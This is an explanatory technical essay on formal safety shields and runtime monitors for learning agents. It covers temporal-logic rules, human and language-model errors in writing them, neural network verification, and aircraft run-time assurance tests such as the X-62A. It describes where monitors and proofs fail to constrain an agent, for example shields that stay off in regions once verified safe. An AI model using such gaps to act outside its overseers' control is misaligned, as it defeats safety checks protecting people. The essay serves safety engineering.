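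### A rule that blocking cannot enforce

Suppose a robot works in a cold store, and the owner wants the door shut after it goes out. "After the robot leaves, the door is eventually closed" becomes

G(leave → F closed)

This rule has no deadline, so no finite record can violate it, which means it is not a safety property. A shield blocks an action only if a violation could become unavoidable afterwards, and leaving the door open for one more step never has that effect. The shield therefore allows it every time, so the door can stay open forever.

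"Closed within five steps" is a safety property:

G(leave → (closed ∨ X closed ∨ XX closed ∨ XXX closed ∨ XXXX closed ∨ XXXXX closed))

With one step per second, STL shortens this to G(leave → F[0,5] closed). Six "open" readings in a row, starting when the robot leaves, now break the rule. If the door takes one step to close, the shield lets the robot wait until the fourth step after leaving and then allows only "close".

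The deadline also changes what the rule means:

| After the robot leaves, the door... | "Eventually" | "Within five steps" |
|---|---|---|
| closes at step 3 and stays closed | kept | kept |
| closes at step 6 and stays closed | kept | broken |
| has been open for 1,000 steps | not broken so far | broken |
| closes at step 3 and opens again at step 4 | kept | kept |

If someone stands in the doorway for ten seconds, the robot can't meet the deadline, though it could still follow the looser rule. The last row is a problem for both formulas because the owner presumably wants the door to stay closed, and neither formula requires that.

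A controller that chooses every action itself can satisfy an "eventually" rule, because it can make the robot close the door. A control that only blocks actions needs a deadline, which somebody has to choose. LTLf helps if the robot ends each run itself, for example by docking for the night. The shield can then block docking until the door is closed, but it can't make the robot dock.

### Limits on speed, force and jerk

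Rules about position alone can also miss what people care about. If the only rule is that a car must never touch a wall, the car may stop so abruptly that it injures its passengers. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, let designers limit how fast the position changes (speed), how fast the speed changes (acceleration) and how fast the acceleration changes (jerk). If s is the position at each step, then

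speed = sₜ − sₜ₋₁

acceleration = sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂

Suppose there is a wall at position 20, and a car's speed can change by at most 1 per step. A car that has just moved from 14 to 17 has a speed of 3, so it must move at least 2 at the next step, to 19, and at least 1 after that, into the wall. Position 17 is safe for a parked car, but a car arriving there from 14 can't avoid the wall without breaking the acceleration limit.

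Designers could already handle this by adding speed and acceleration to the model by hand, but Cano and colleagues' algorithm does it automatically. A limit on acceleration involves three positions in a row. Cano and colleagues show that the shield needs to store only two, because the position the car is about to reach supplies the third, and they prove that this is the least memory that works in general. On a road with 100 positions, this means considering 10,000 pairs instead of a million triples. Another version of the algorithm first discards every pair that breaks the speed limit, which leaves fewer than 700 pairs when the top speed is 3. Both versions substantially reduced computation in the experiments.

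These limits can also be too strict. A car travelling at 20 m/s stops within 25 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s², but needs 100 metres at a comfortable 2 m/s². If comfort is an absolute rule, the shield must keep the car four times as far from everything, because the car may never brake harder, even for a pedestrian. Passengers would probably want the car to exceed the comfort limit in an emergency. The language allows exceptions, such as harder braking closer to an obstacle, but whoever writes the rule has to think of them.

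### How well people read and write the formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL. The audience knew something about LTL, but neither they nor the speaker noticed the mistake. The study asked students from a university logic course and researchers who had used LTL before to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

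| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For the can robot, that would mean writing low → X home instead of G(low → X home). The shorter formula applies only to the first step, so if the battery starts full, it never requires anything. Many students also wrongly believed that "x until y" can be true even if y never happens.

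Another common mistake was writing G(red) U (not red) to describe a light that is red until it goes off. G(red) means that the light stays red forever, so it can't go off later. Under the usual definition of "until", the formula is therefore true only if the light is off from the start, although Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested a task closer to approving a rule for use. They showed 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, a simple game of capture the flag and an STL rule for one team. The participants decided whether every plan that followed the rule would win. If not, they said whether the rule allowed a losing plan or no plan at all. Each participant judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average. Half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

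The participants tended to approve rules, including bad ones. Those familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference, although people preferred the text. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers that claimed people could easily interpret such formulas, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

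The participants were new to the game, and an engineer with years of experience with one machine might do better. But the rules were much simpler than those for a real robot. Anyone who relies on a person to approve formulas should therefore have evidence that the person can spot bad ones.

### How well language models translate

Language models can now write many of these formulas. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested two recent models on three collections of English sentences. A program marked an answer correct if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula.

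| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions for a robot that visits places, moves objects and takes photos | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| 1,992 sentences about coloured regions, many with complicated formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% |

The sentences about colours come from Bayat, Ozay and colleagues' *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026). They generated formulas at random, so many are more convoluted than anything an engineer would write. In their own tests, Claude Opus 4.7 got right 68% of the sentences that used abstract placeholders and 48% of those that described a robot's task. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. The newer model's 74% suggests rapid progress, though Schön and colleagues used a different selection of sentences and a different prompt.

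Real requirements cause other problems. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from real software documents and tried six models. The best on the first attempt, GPT-5.2, was right 83% of the time. But one short requirement defeated most of them, with only 17% of the answers correct. It permits a manual override except in two special conditions. A typical answer was, in effect,

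G(neither condition → X override permitted)

This formula specifies when the override must be available but never forbids it. A shield built from it would do nothing in the cases the exception was meant to cover.

A translator also has to connect the words to the right sensors and objects. *GinSign* (2025) reports that NL2TL, an older translator, got the logical structure right in 95% to 99% of cases, but its accuracy fell to 46% to 60% when the terms also had to match the actual system. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found a similarly large drop.

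Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translator that checks whether its formulas are well-formed, whether anything could satisfy them and whether they rule anything out. On a hard test set, 86% of the formulas passed all three checks but only 28% had the right meaning, so more than half passed with the wrong meaning.

Bayat and colleagues' program instead uses fixed templates to turn the formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it. The user can then check an English version that is faithful to the formula, but Siu and colleagues' participants approved bad rules even when the rules were in plain English.

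The translator can also refuse when it is unsure. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) translates each formula back into English to compare it with the original sentence, and also checks whether five repeated attempts agree. This was tested on STL formulas written by GPT-5.2, about 48% of which were wrong. When the system was set to accept a wrong formula for at most 10% of all sentences, it accepted only 35% of the formulas, and up to 29% of those could still be wrong. An older model trained specifically on this kind of data was wrong only about 2% of the time.

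Sometimes the English itself is the problem. In the same test data, 114 sentences appear with conflicting formulas, so no translator could get them all right.

### Ready-made patterns

The mine rover's results were better partly because its commands combine a fixed set of rule types with 36 fixed statements about the mine. Schön and colleagues also built a small translator that answers multiple-choice questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one. It reached 95.4% on the rover and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Its formulas are always well-formed, but if a user wants a rule that isn't on the list, it can only produce a different rule.

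If a control has 20 rules and each has a 97.2% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is only 57%.

The idea of patterns is much older than language models. In the late 1990s, researchers collected 555 specifications and sorted them into eight common types. Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, in *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use four of these in a system called WiseML:

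- **Absence:** A never happens.
- **Universality:** A is always true.
- **Precedence:** B happens only after A has happened.
- **Response:** whenever A happens, B eventually follows.

The designer picks a pattern, fills in A and B, and adds a context in which the rule applies. Each rule gets its own monitor. All monitors change the reward, and some also block violations. In 150 randomly generated grid worlds, WiseML blocked every violation, and the agent learned up to 55% faster than without it.

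Patterns spare designers from writing formulas, but the patterns themselves must be correct. Mallozzi and colleagues print the absence pattern as C → G(not A), where C is the context. Suppose C is "in the kitchen" and A is "driving fast". Read as ordinary LTL, the formula checks the context only at the start. A robot that starts in the kitchen must then never drive fast anywhere, while one that starts in the hall is allowed to drive fast in the kitchen. WiseML's monitors check the context as the agent moves, which corresponds to G(C → not A). The difference between the two formulas resembles the missing "always" in Greenman and colleagues' study.

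The response pattern has the same form as the earlier rule about the cold-store door. If a monitor ever reports a violation of this pattern, it must be applying a deadline that the formula doesn't contain.

### When the rules conflict

Each rule can be reasonable by itself and still clash with another. The following case uses numbers from an example by Rodríguez and colleagues. Every second, some amount of water flows into a tank, and the control then chooses how much to let out, both in whole litres:

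- G(inflow < 10 → X(outflow > 9))
- G(inflow ≥ 10 → outflow ≤ inflow)

A control that always lets out 10 litres satisfies both rules. If the 9 is changed to a 10, each rule is still easy to satisfy alone, but the two conflict when 9 litres flow in and then 10, because the outflow must then be both more than 10 and at most 10.

The designers need to know whether the control can keep both rules whatever the environment does, a property called *realizability*. Finding one sequence of events that satisfies both rules is not enough, because a steady inflow of 20 litres still would. The backward search for a shield answers this, since the rules are realizable only if the starting state is in the winning region. In Bayat and colleagues' robot task, about 3% of the correctly translated requirements that their program could handle had no controller.

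If the check fails, the designers can relax a rule or change the machine. They can also assume, for example, that the inflow never rises from below 10 to exactly 10. This removes the conflict from the model, but the guarantee then depends on the assumption.

When rules conflict, people have to decide which one gives way. De Giacomo and colleagues attach a reward to each rule and add the rewards up, so an agent that can't satisfy every rule collects as much as it can. But three minor rules worth 4 points each would outweigh a major rule worth 10. A strict order of priority avoids this, though Neufeld and colleagues found that it can make an agent neglect everything below the top rule. A program can show that someone has to choose which rules matter most, but it can't make that choice.

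### Written rules and human judgement

Limits can also be learned from people instead of written down. Mallozzi and colleagues compare WiseML with Human Intervention RL, an earlier method in which a person watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. The person's decisions are then used to train a program that takes over the blocking. Such a program can recognise dangers that nobody has put into words, but it can also miss some. If it catches 99.9% of dangerous actions, about ten of every 10,000 that an exploring agent tries will get through. A monitor that enforces a written rule, by contrast, blocks every violation of that rule that its sensors can detect.

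People can also debate a written rule before anything happens. The owner of the cold store can object to five steps and ask for ten. With a trained blocker, the owner can only test it on cases. The studies by Greenman and Siu weaken this argument, because people often misread the formulas they would debate. But a program can still compare two versions of a formula exactly.

People seem to judge single cases more reliably than they write rules. Greenman and colleagues also asked students and researchers whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. They found a misconception in only about one in eight of the first student group's answers and one in thirty of the researchers' answers. These were yes-or-no questions, so some of the right answers were luck.

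This suggests using human judgement to test written rules. The data set in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* includes sequences that follow each rule and sequences that break it, so that a program can check a new formula against them. A program could also look for a sequence on which two candidate formulas give different verdicts, such as one where the door closes at step 6, and ask the owner which verdict is right, so that the owner would never have to read a formula.

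Such tests can find only errors that involve things the sequences record. The restraining bolt at the party tracks each guest's age, drinks and snacks. It has no entry for allergies, so no test sequence could show that the rule lets the robot serve peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them. A person watching the robot might stop it, but only if they knew about the allergy.

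## What does checking the control prove?

Engineers who describe a control as "verified" may have checked any of four claims:

- **The rule is right.** Keeping it prevents the harm that people care about.
- **The environment model is right.** It allows everything that can really happen.
- **The design is right.** The control keeps the rule in any environment that fits the model.
- **The software is right.** The program on the machine does what the design specifies.

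A proof usually covers only the design, but an accident can happen if any of the four is false. The braking car from earlier can illustrate this. Fulton and colleagues give the general test for such a car, which may accelerate at speed v and distance d from an obstacle only if

2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

Here A is the car's acceleration, b its braking rate and ε the longest time between two decisions. At 10 m/s, with A = 2, b = 5 and ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is 173.5, so d must be at least 17.35 metres, as before.

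Suppose the car is exactly 17.35 metres from a wall and accelerates, as the test allows. The processor is busy with another task, so the next decision comes after 1 second instead of 0.5. By then the car has covered 11 metres and reached 12 m/s. It needs 14.4 metres to stop but has only 6.35, so it hits the wall at about 9 m/s. The car crashes because the software took longer than the half second the design allows between decisions, even though the proof is correct and the brakes and the road behave as the model predicts.

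The same car can also crash because one of the other claims is false:

| False claim | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Rule | A pedestrian is standing 5 metres in front of the wall, and the rule mentions only the wall |
| Model | The road is wet, so the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead of 5 |
| Design | The test allows acceleration from 10 metres away, because the engineers forgot the distance the car covers before its next decision |

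Checking the proof by machine would catch only the design error.

### What a proof covers

Shield algorithms build the control directly from the rule and the model, so the design is correct by construction. Model checking suits controls that people designed another way. It searches every state that the control can reach in the model, and if the control can break the rule, it produces a sequence of events that leads to the violation.

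Both methods take the rule and the model as given, and neither normally examines the running program. For example, if TempestPy's users made a mistake in the function they write to translate observations, a correct shield would block the wrong actions. Engineers can also use formal tools to examine a program directly, as the Perseverance rover's engineers did with its landing software.

A machine-checked proof can cover infinitely many states, but people then have to trust the program that checks it. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) reports that the part of KeYmaera X that must be correct has fewer than 2,000 lines of code. Researchers have also checked the underlying logic in two other proof assistants. The arithmetic is harder to trust because KeYmaera X hands it to much larger programs such as Mathematica. Those programs can supply evidence for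 checking their answers, but in practice this works only for problems of medium complexity.

Platzer stresses that such a proof is still about a model. Proving that a model of a bouncing ball is safe doesn't make any car safer, even if someone renames the file "car". The model in his example is wrong even for a real ball, because it assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. KeYmaera X can prove that this ideal ball never rises above its starting height, but a model monitor attached to a real ball would report a mismatch at the first bounce.

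The conclusion also happens to be true of the real ball, which bounces lower each time. So a wrong model doesn't always make a control unsafe, but a proof based on that model is no longer a reason to believe the control is safe.

### From the proof to the running program

The monitors that KeYmaera X generates use exact real numbers, but computers round numbers. If a robot is almost exactly at its safety limit, a rounding error could change the monitor's result from "unsafe" to "safe". Platzer describes VeriPhy, a chain of tools that deals with this problem. It starts from a model proved safe in KeYmaera X and produces machine code for a monitor, with a proof for each step.

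*HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for programs that also have to run fast. Its main example is a monitor that checks whether a robot may proceed. The monitor compares the distance to an obstacle with a minimum that depends on the robot's speed. Others had already proved the formula safe in KeYmaera X.

The rounded calculation can't always match the exact one, so Zaliva and colleagues require only that it never return "safe" when the exact result is "unsafe", and they accept unnecessary stops. They calculate that rounding can change the two sides of the comparison by at most 2 × 10⁻¹³ and 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ metres. The program therefore lets the robot proceed only if the distance exceeds the minimum by more than the sum of these two bounds, 1.11 × 10⁻¹² metres, about a hundredth of the width of an atom.

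That margin is valid only for speeds up to 20 m/s and positions within 5 kilometres of the origin. The proof also ends at LLVM IR, a low-level language that a compiler still has to translate into machine code. Zaliva and colleagues leave this last step to other projects.

Verifying a 368-line monitor took about 80,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. Most of those lines are reusable, but someone would have to assemble a new final proof by hand for each new program. The proof covers what the program does with its inputs, not whether the robot's sensors measured the distance correctly.

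### What counting failures can show

Unlike these proofs, tests on the real machine can expose a failure whether it was caused by the rule, the model, the design or the software. But rare failures are as hard to rule out here as they were for the learned filters. To show with 95% confidence that a machine fails less than once in a million hours, engineers would need about 3 million hours without a failure, or 340 years of continuous operation.

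Fulton and colleagues consider a purely statistical case for self-driving cars impractical for this reason. They add that even a slight modification would require the testing to start again. This matters for an agent that keeps learning, because it modifies itself all the time. To show the danger of assuming that a modified system is still safe, Fulton and colleagues cite fatal accidents involving the Boeing 737 MAX and an Uber self-driving car.

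The sampling guarantees described earlier for learned environment models support only the claim about the model, and only while the environment stays as it was during sampling.

### Checking the neural network itself

Engineers can also try to show that a trained agent would be safe without any outside control. A verifier such as Marabou takes a network, a set of inputs and a forbidden kind of output. It either finds an input in the set that produces a forbidden output or proves that none exists. For example, it might search all inputs with an obstacle close on the left for one that makes the network output "turn left".

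In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents to reach a target among obstacles in a simple simulation called Particle World. The five best had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier Marabou found inputs for which each of them would act unsafely. Corsi and colleagues report that none of the hundreds of trained networks they analysed was safe for every input.

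A hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, so the two results don't conflict. In further runs without a shield, the five agents had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. Marabou's search covers inputs that might almost never occur, so a failure it finds does not show how likely an accident is.

This kind of verification is computationally hard (the general problem is NP-complete), and Corsi and colleagues note that nobody knows how to apply it to large language models. It also supports only a claim about the design. Someone still has to decide which outputs are dangerous for which inputs, which requires a rule and a model of the environment.

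### Running the shield only where it is needed

A failed check shows that the network is unsafe but doesn't give the engineers a safe action to use instead. A shield supplies one, but it normally checks every decision, even though most are harmless. In Particle World, the shield prevented every collision while replacing only 5% to 11% of the agents' actions, but it made the computation take 31 to 40 times as long.

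Corsi and colleagues therefore combine the two methods:

1. **Split the inputs into regions.** A program samples points in each region and looks for unsafe decisions. It keeps dividing regions until it either finds no unsafe decision in a region or gives up and marks the region as unsafe.
2. **Verify the regions that look safe.** Marabou searches each of these for an unsafe decision that the samples missed. If it finds one, the region joins the unsafe list.
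3. **Merge the unsafe regions.** Particle World had about 60,000 of them on average, and looking through such a long list at every step would use up much of the saving. Merging neighbours may add some safe inputs to the list, so that the shield runs more often than necessary, but it never removes an unsafe one.
4. **Simplify the description.** A solver can turn the list into a compact logical formula.
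5. **Run the shield only in the unsafe regions.** Elsewhere, the network's own decision takes effect without a check.

The table gives the range over five agents for each task. In Mapless Navigation, a robot has to find its way through an unknown area using only its own sensors. Computing times are relative to an agent with no shield.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that the shield checked | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |
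| Computing time, shield always on | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Computing time, shield only where needed | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Saving | 41% to 65% | 21% to 71% |

If a network needs 1 millisecond per decision, a 40-fold overhead means each decision takes 40 milliseconds. In the best Particle World case, the new method reduced this to about 14 milliseconds. Corsi and colleagues left out step 4 when they measured these times because that step made the program slightly slower.

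They also skipped step 2 in Mapless Navigation to save time, so the largest savings in the table have only a probabilistic guarantee. In Particle World, step 2 took about two hours per agent on a cluster of 160 processors.

The saving has another drawback when the agent is still learning. An ordinary shield's proof holds however the agent changes, but here the shield is off wherever the current network is provably safe, and further training could make the network unsafe there. Corsi and colleagues hope to use the method during training, but engineers would have to repeat the verification after each update or turn the shield back on everywhere.

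### Certificates that a network learns

Another way to prove that a trained policy is safe is to find a *certificate*, a function of the state whose properties imply safety. The barrier functions described earlier are one example. Certificates are difficult to find by hand, so researchers train a neural network to represent one and then check that it has the required properties.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, do this for systems with random disturbances. They train a policy together with a function V that must meet four conditions:

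- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1.
- V falls on average at every step until the system reaches its target or V exceeds λ.

Together these limit the risk, just as bad odds limit a gambler. Someone who starts an unfavourable game with £1, and can't go into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20. Likewise, if λ is 20, the system has at most a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state before its target.

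This covers runs of any length, which sampling often cannot do. Žikelić and colleagues point out that a system can fail by never reaching its target, which no finite test run can show.

For long tasks, Žikelić and colleagues train a separate policy and certificate for each stage and combine the guarantees. Five stages guaranteed at 95% each give only 77% overall, while five at 99% give 95%. They therefore also prove a tighter limit on the risk than earlier work did for the same kind of certificate.

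Without the check, a learned certificate guarantees nothing, because the conditions must hold in every state and the network may satisfy them only at the points used in training. Žikelić and colleagues assume that the set of states is bounded and that a small change of state has a limited effect in the equations, so checking finitely many points can cover all the others. The check also requires knowing the equations and the probabilities of the disturbances.

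Their test used a single simulated environment with nine rooms. The neural reachability method described earlier handled up to 80 variables, but its results are approximate.

### What aviation has tested and proved

Aviation authorities normally expect developers to document how they designed and checked every critical program, which is hard to do for a neural network. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) offers an alternative called *run-time assurance*. Developers may leave a complex function unassured if they surround it with components that do meet the usual requirements. ASTM wrote the standard mainly for unmanned aircraft, and an appendix describes a machine-learning autopilot.

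In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the Simplex design with an added input manager that checks incoming data. They call the fallback controller a *recovery function*. If the complex function's task requires the strictest level of assurance, all the components around it need that level too.

The developers also have to examine the whole range of conditions in which the complex function is meant to operate. They must forbid operation wherever they lack either a monitor that can detect misbehaviour or a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. For example, a drone whose only recovery function is to land must not fly over water.

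According to ASTM, developers can update the complex function after certification with few other changes, which suits an agent that keeps learning. But the standard doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software, where the car's late decision might arise. Developers who follow the standard end up with requirements they must still verify, so following it doesn't by itself prove that any aircraft is safe.

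The best-tested control of this kind is probably the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, which protects a human pilot rather than a learned controller. Air Combat Command reports that in tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent trials, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 560.

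The Air Force began fielding the system in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, with the latest save in July 2020. This is good evidence that the control is useful. Calculating its failure rate in service would also require counting the times it should have acted and didn't.

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16. In flight, the aircraft slightly exceeded its load limit, even though a simple proof had ruled this out. In their model, the load follows the command with a lag and never overshoots, so capping the command is enough to keep the load within the limit. The aircraft exceeded the limit because the model was slightly inaccurate, not because the design was wrong.

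Learned controllers have flown the same aircraft. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) is the official account of 21 test flights that included mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

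Kohler writes that the flights proved such AI can be used safely in aerospace. In Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for the US defence research agency DARPA, described the narrower aim of showing that the team could safely *test* AI agents in air combat. The flights are better evidence for that than for any claim about the agents. Even 21 flights without trouble would be compatible with trouble on up to 13% of flights, and the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way.

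An official quoted by AFRL credits the X-62A's "safety trip system", an outside control, with letting the team update an agent and fly it again within hours.

Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* reports that, in further tests in April 2026, an AI agent used live infrared data to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* counts 27 such intercepts over eight flights. According to ExecutiveGov, a parallel programme tested improved safety protocols, and both efforts were meant to show that the aircraft could follow an AI's commands without exceeding limits set by its users. These were flight demonstrations, and none of the accounts mentions a proof.

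### What a full safety case would need

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The robot monitor in *HELIX* has strong evidence for its design and most of its software, while the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system has evidence from years of service. A safety case for a learning agent's control would need both kinds of evidence and more.

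Evidence for the rule has to come from a search for hazards by people who know the operation. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes such a search, using a method that grew out of Leveson's work on accidents. It examines a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers an aircraft back into formation while an outside control prevents collisions. One requirement that came from the search is that the aircraft must stay safe for any reasonable speed, turn rate and altitude of the lead aircraft. A simple rule against collisions would not include this requirement.

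For the model, the engineers would need measurements from the whole range of conditions in which the agent may operate. They can also test the control on a more detailed model than the one used to design it. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) did this in simulation, with a controller trained by reinforcement learning and a model of the X-62A based on flight data. During operation, a model monitor should keep checking the model, and the agent should stay far enough from any hazard that the fallback controller has time to act.

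A machine-checked proof can support the design if it accounts for sensor errors, delays and the fallback controller. For the software, the engineers would need verified code or conventional certification, as well as timings of its slowest decisions on the actual processor under full load.

Engineers would also need to test the complete machine with something that deliberately tries to break the rule. A well-trained agent may hardly ever trigger the control, so ordinary operation is a weak test of whether the control works. The plan for the formation flight therefore includes tests with a scripted controller as well as the neural network. Engineers could also delay a sensor reading or weaken the brakes to see whether the monitor reacts in time.

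Finally, engineers have to state in the safety case which changes would invalidate parts of it. Further training would if the shield switches off in regions where they verified the network, but not if an ordinary shield checks every action. If the control learns a new environment model, engineers need new evidence for that model before they loosen any limit that depends on it.
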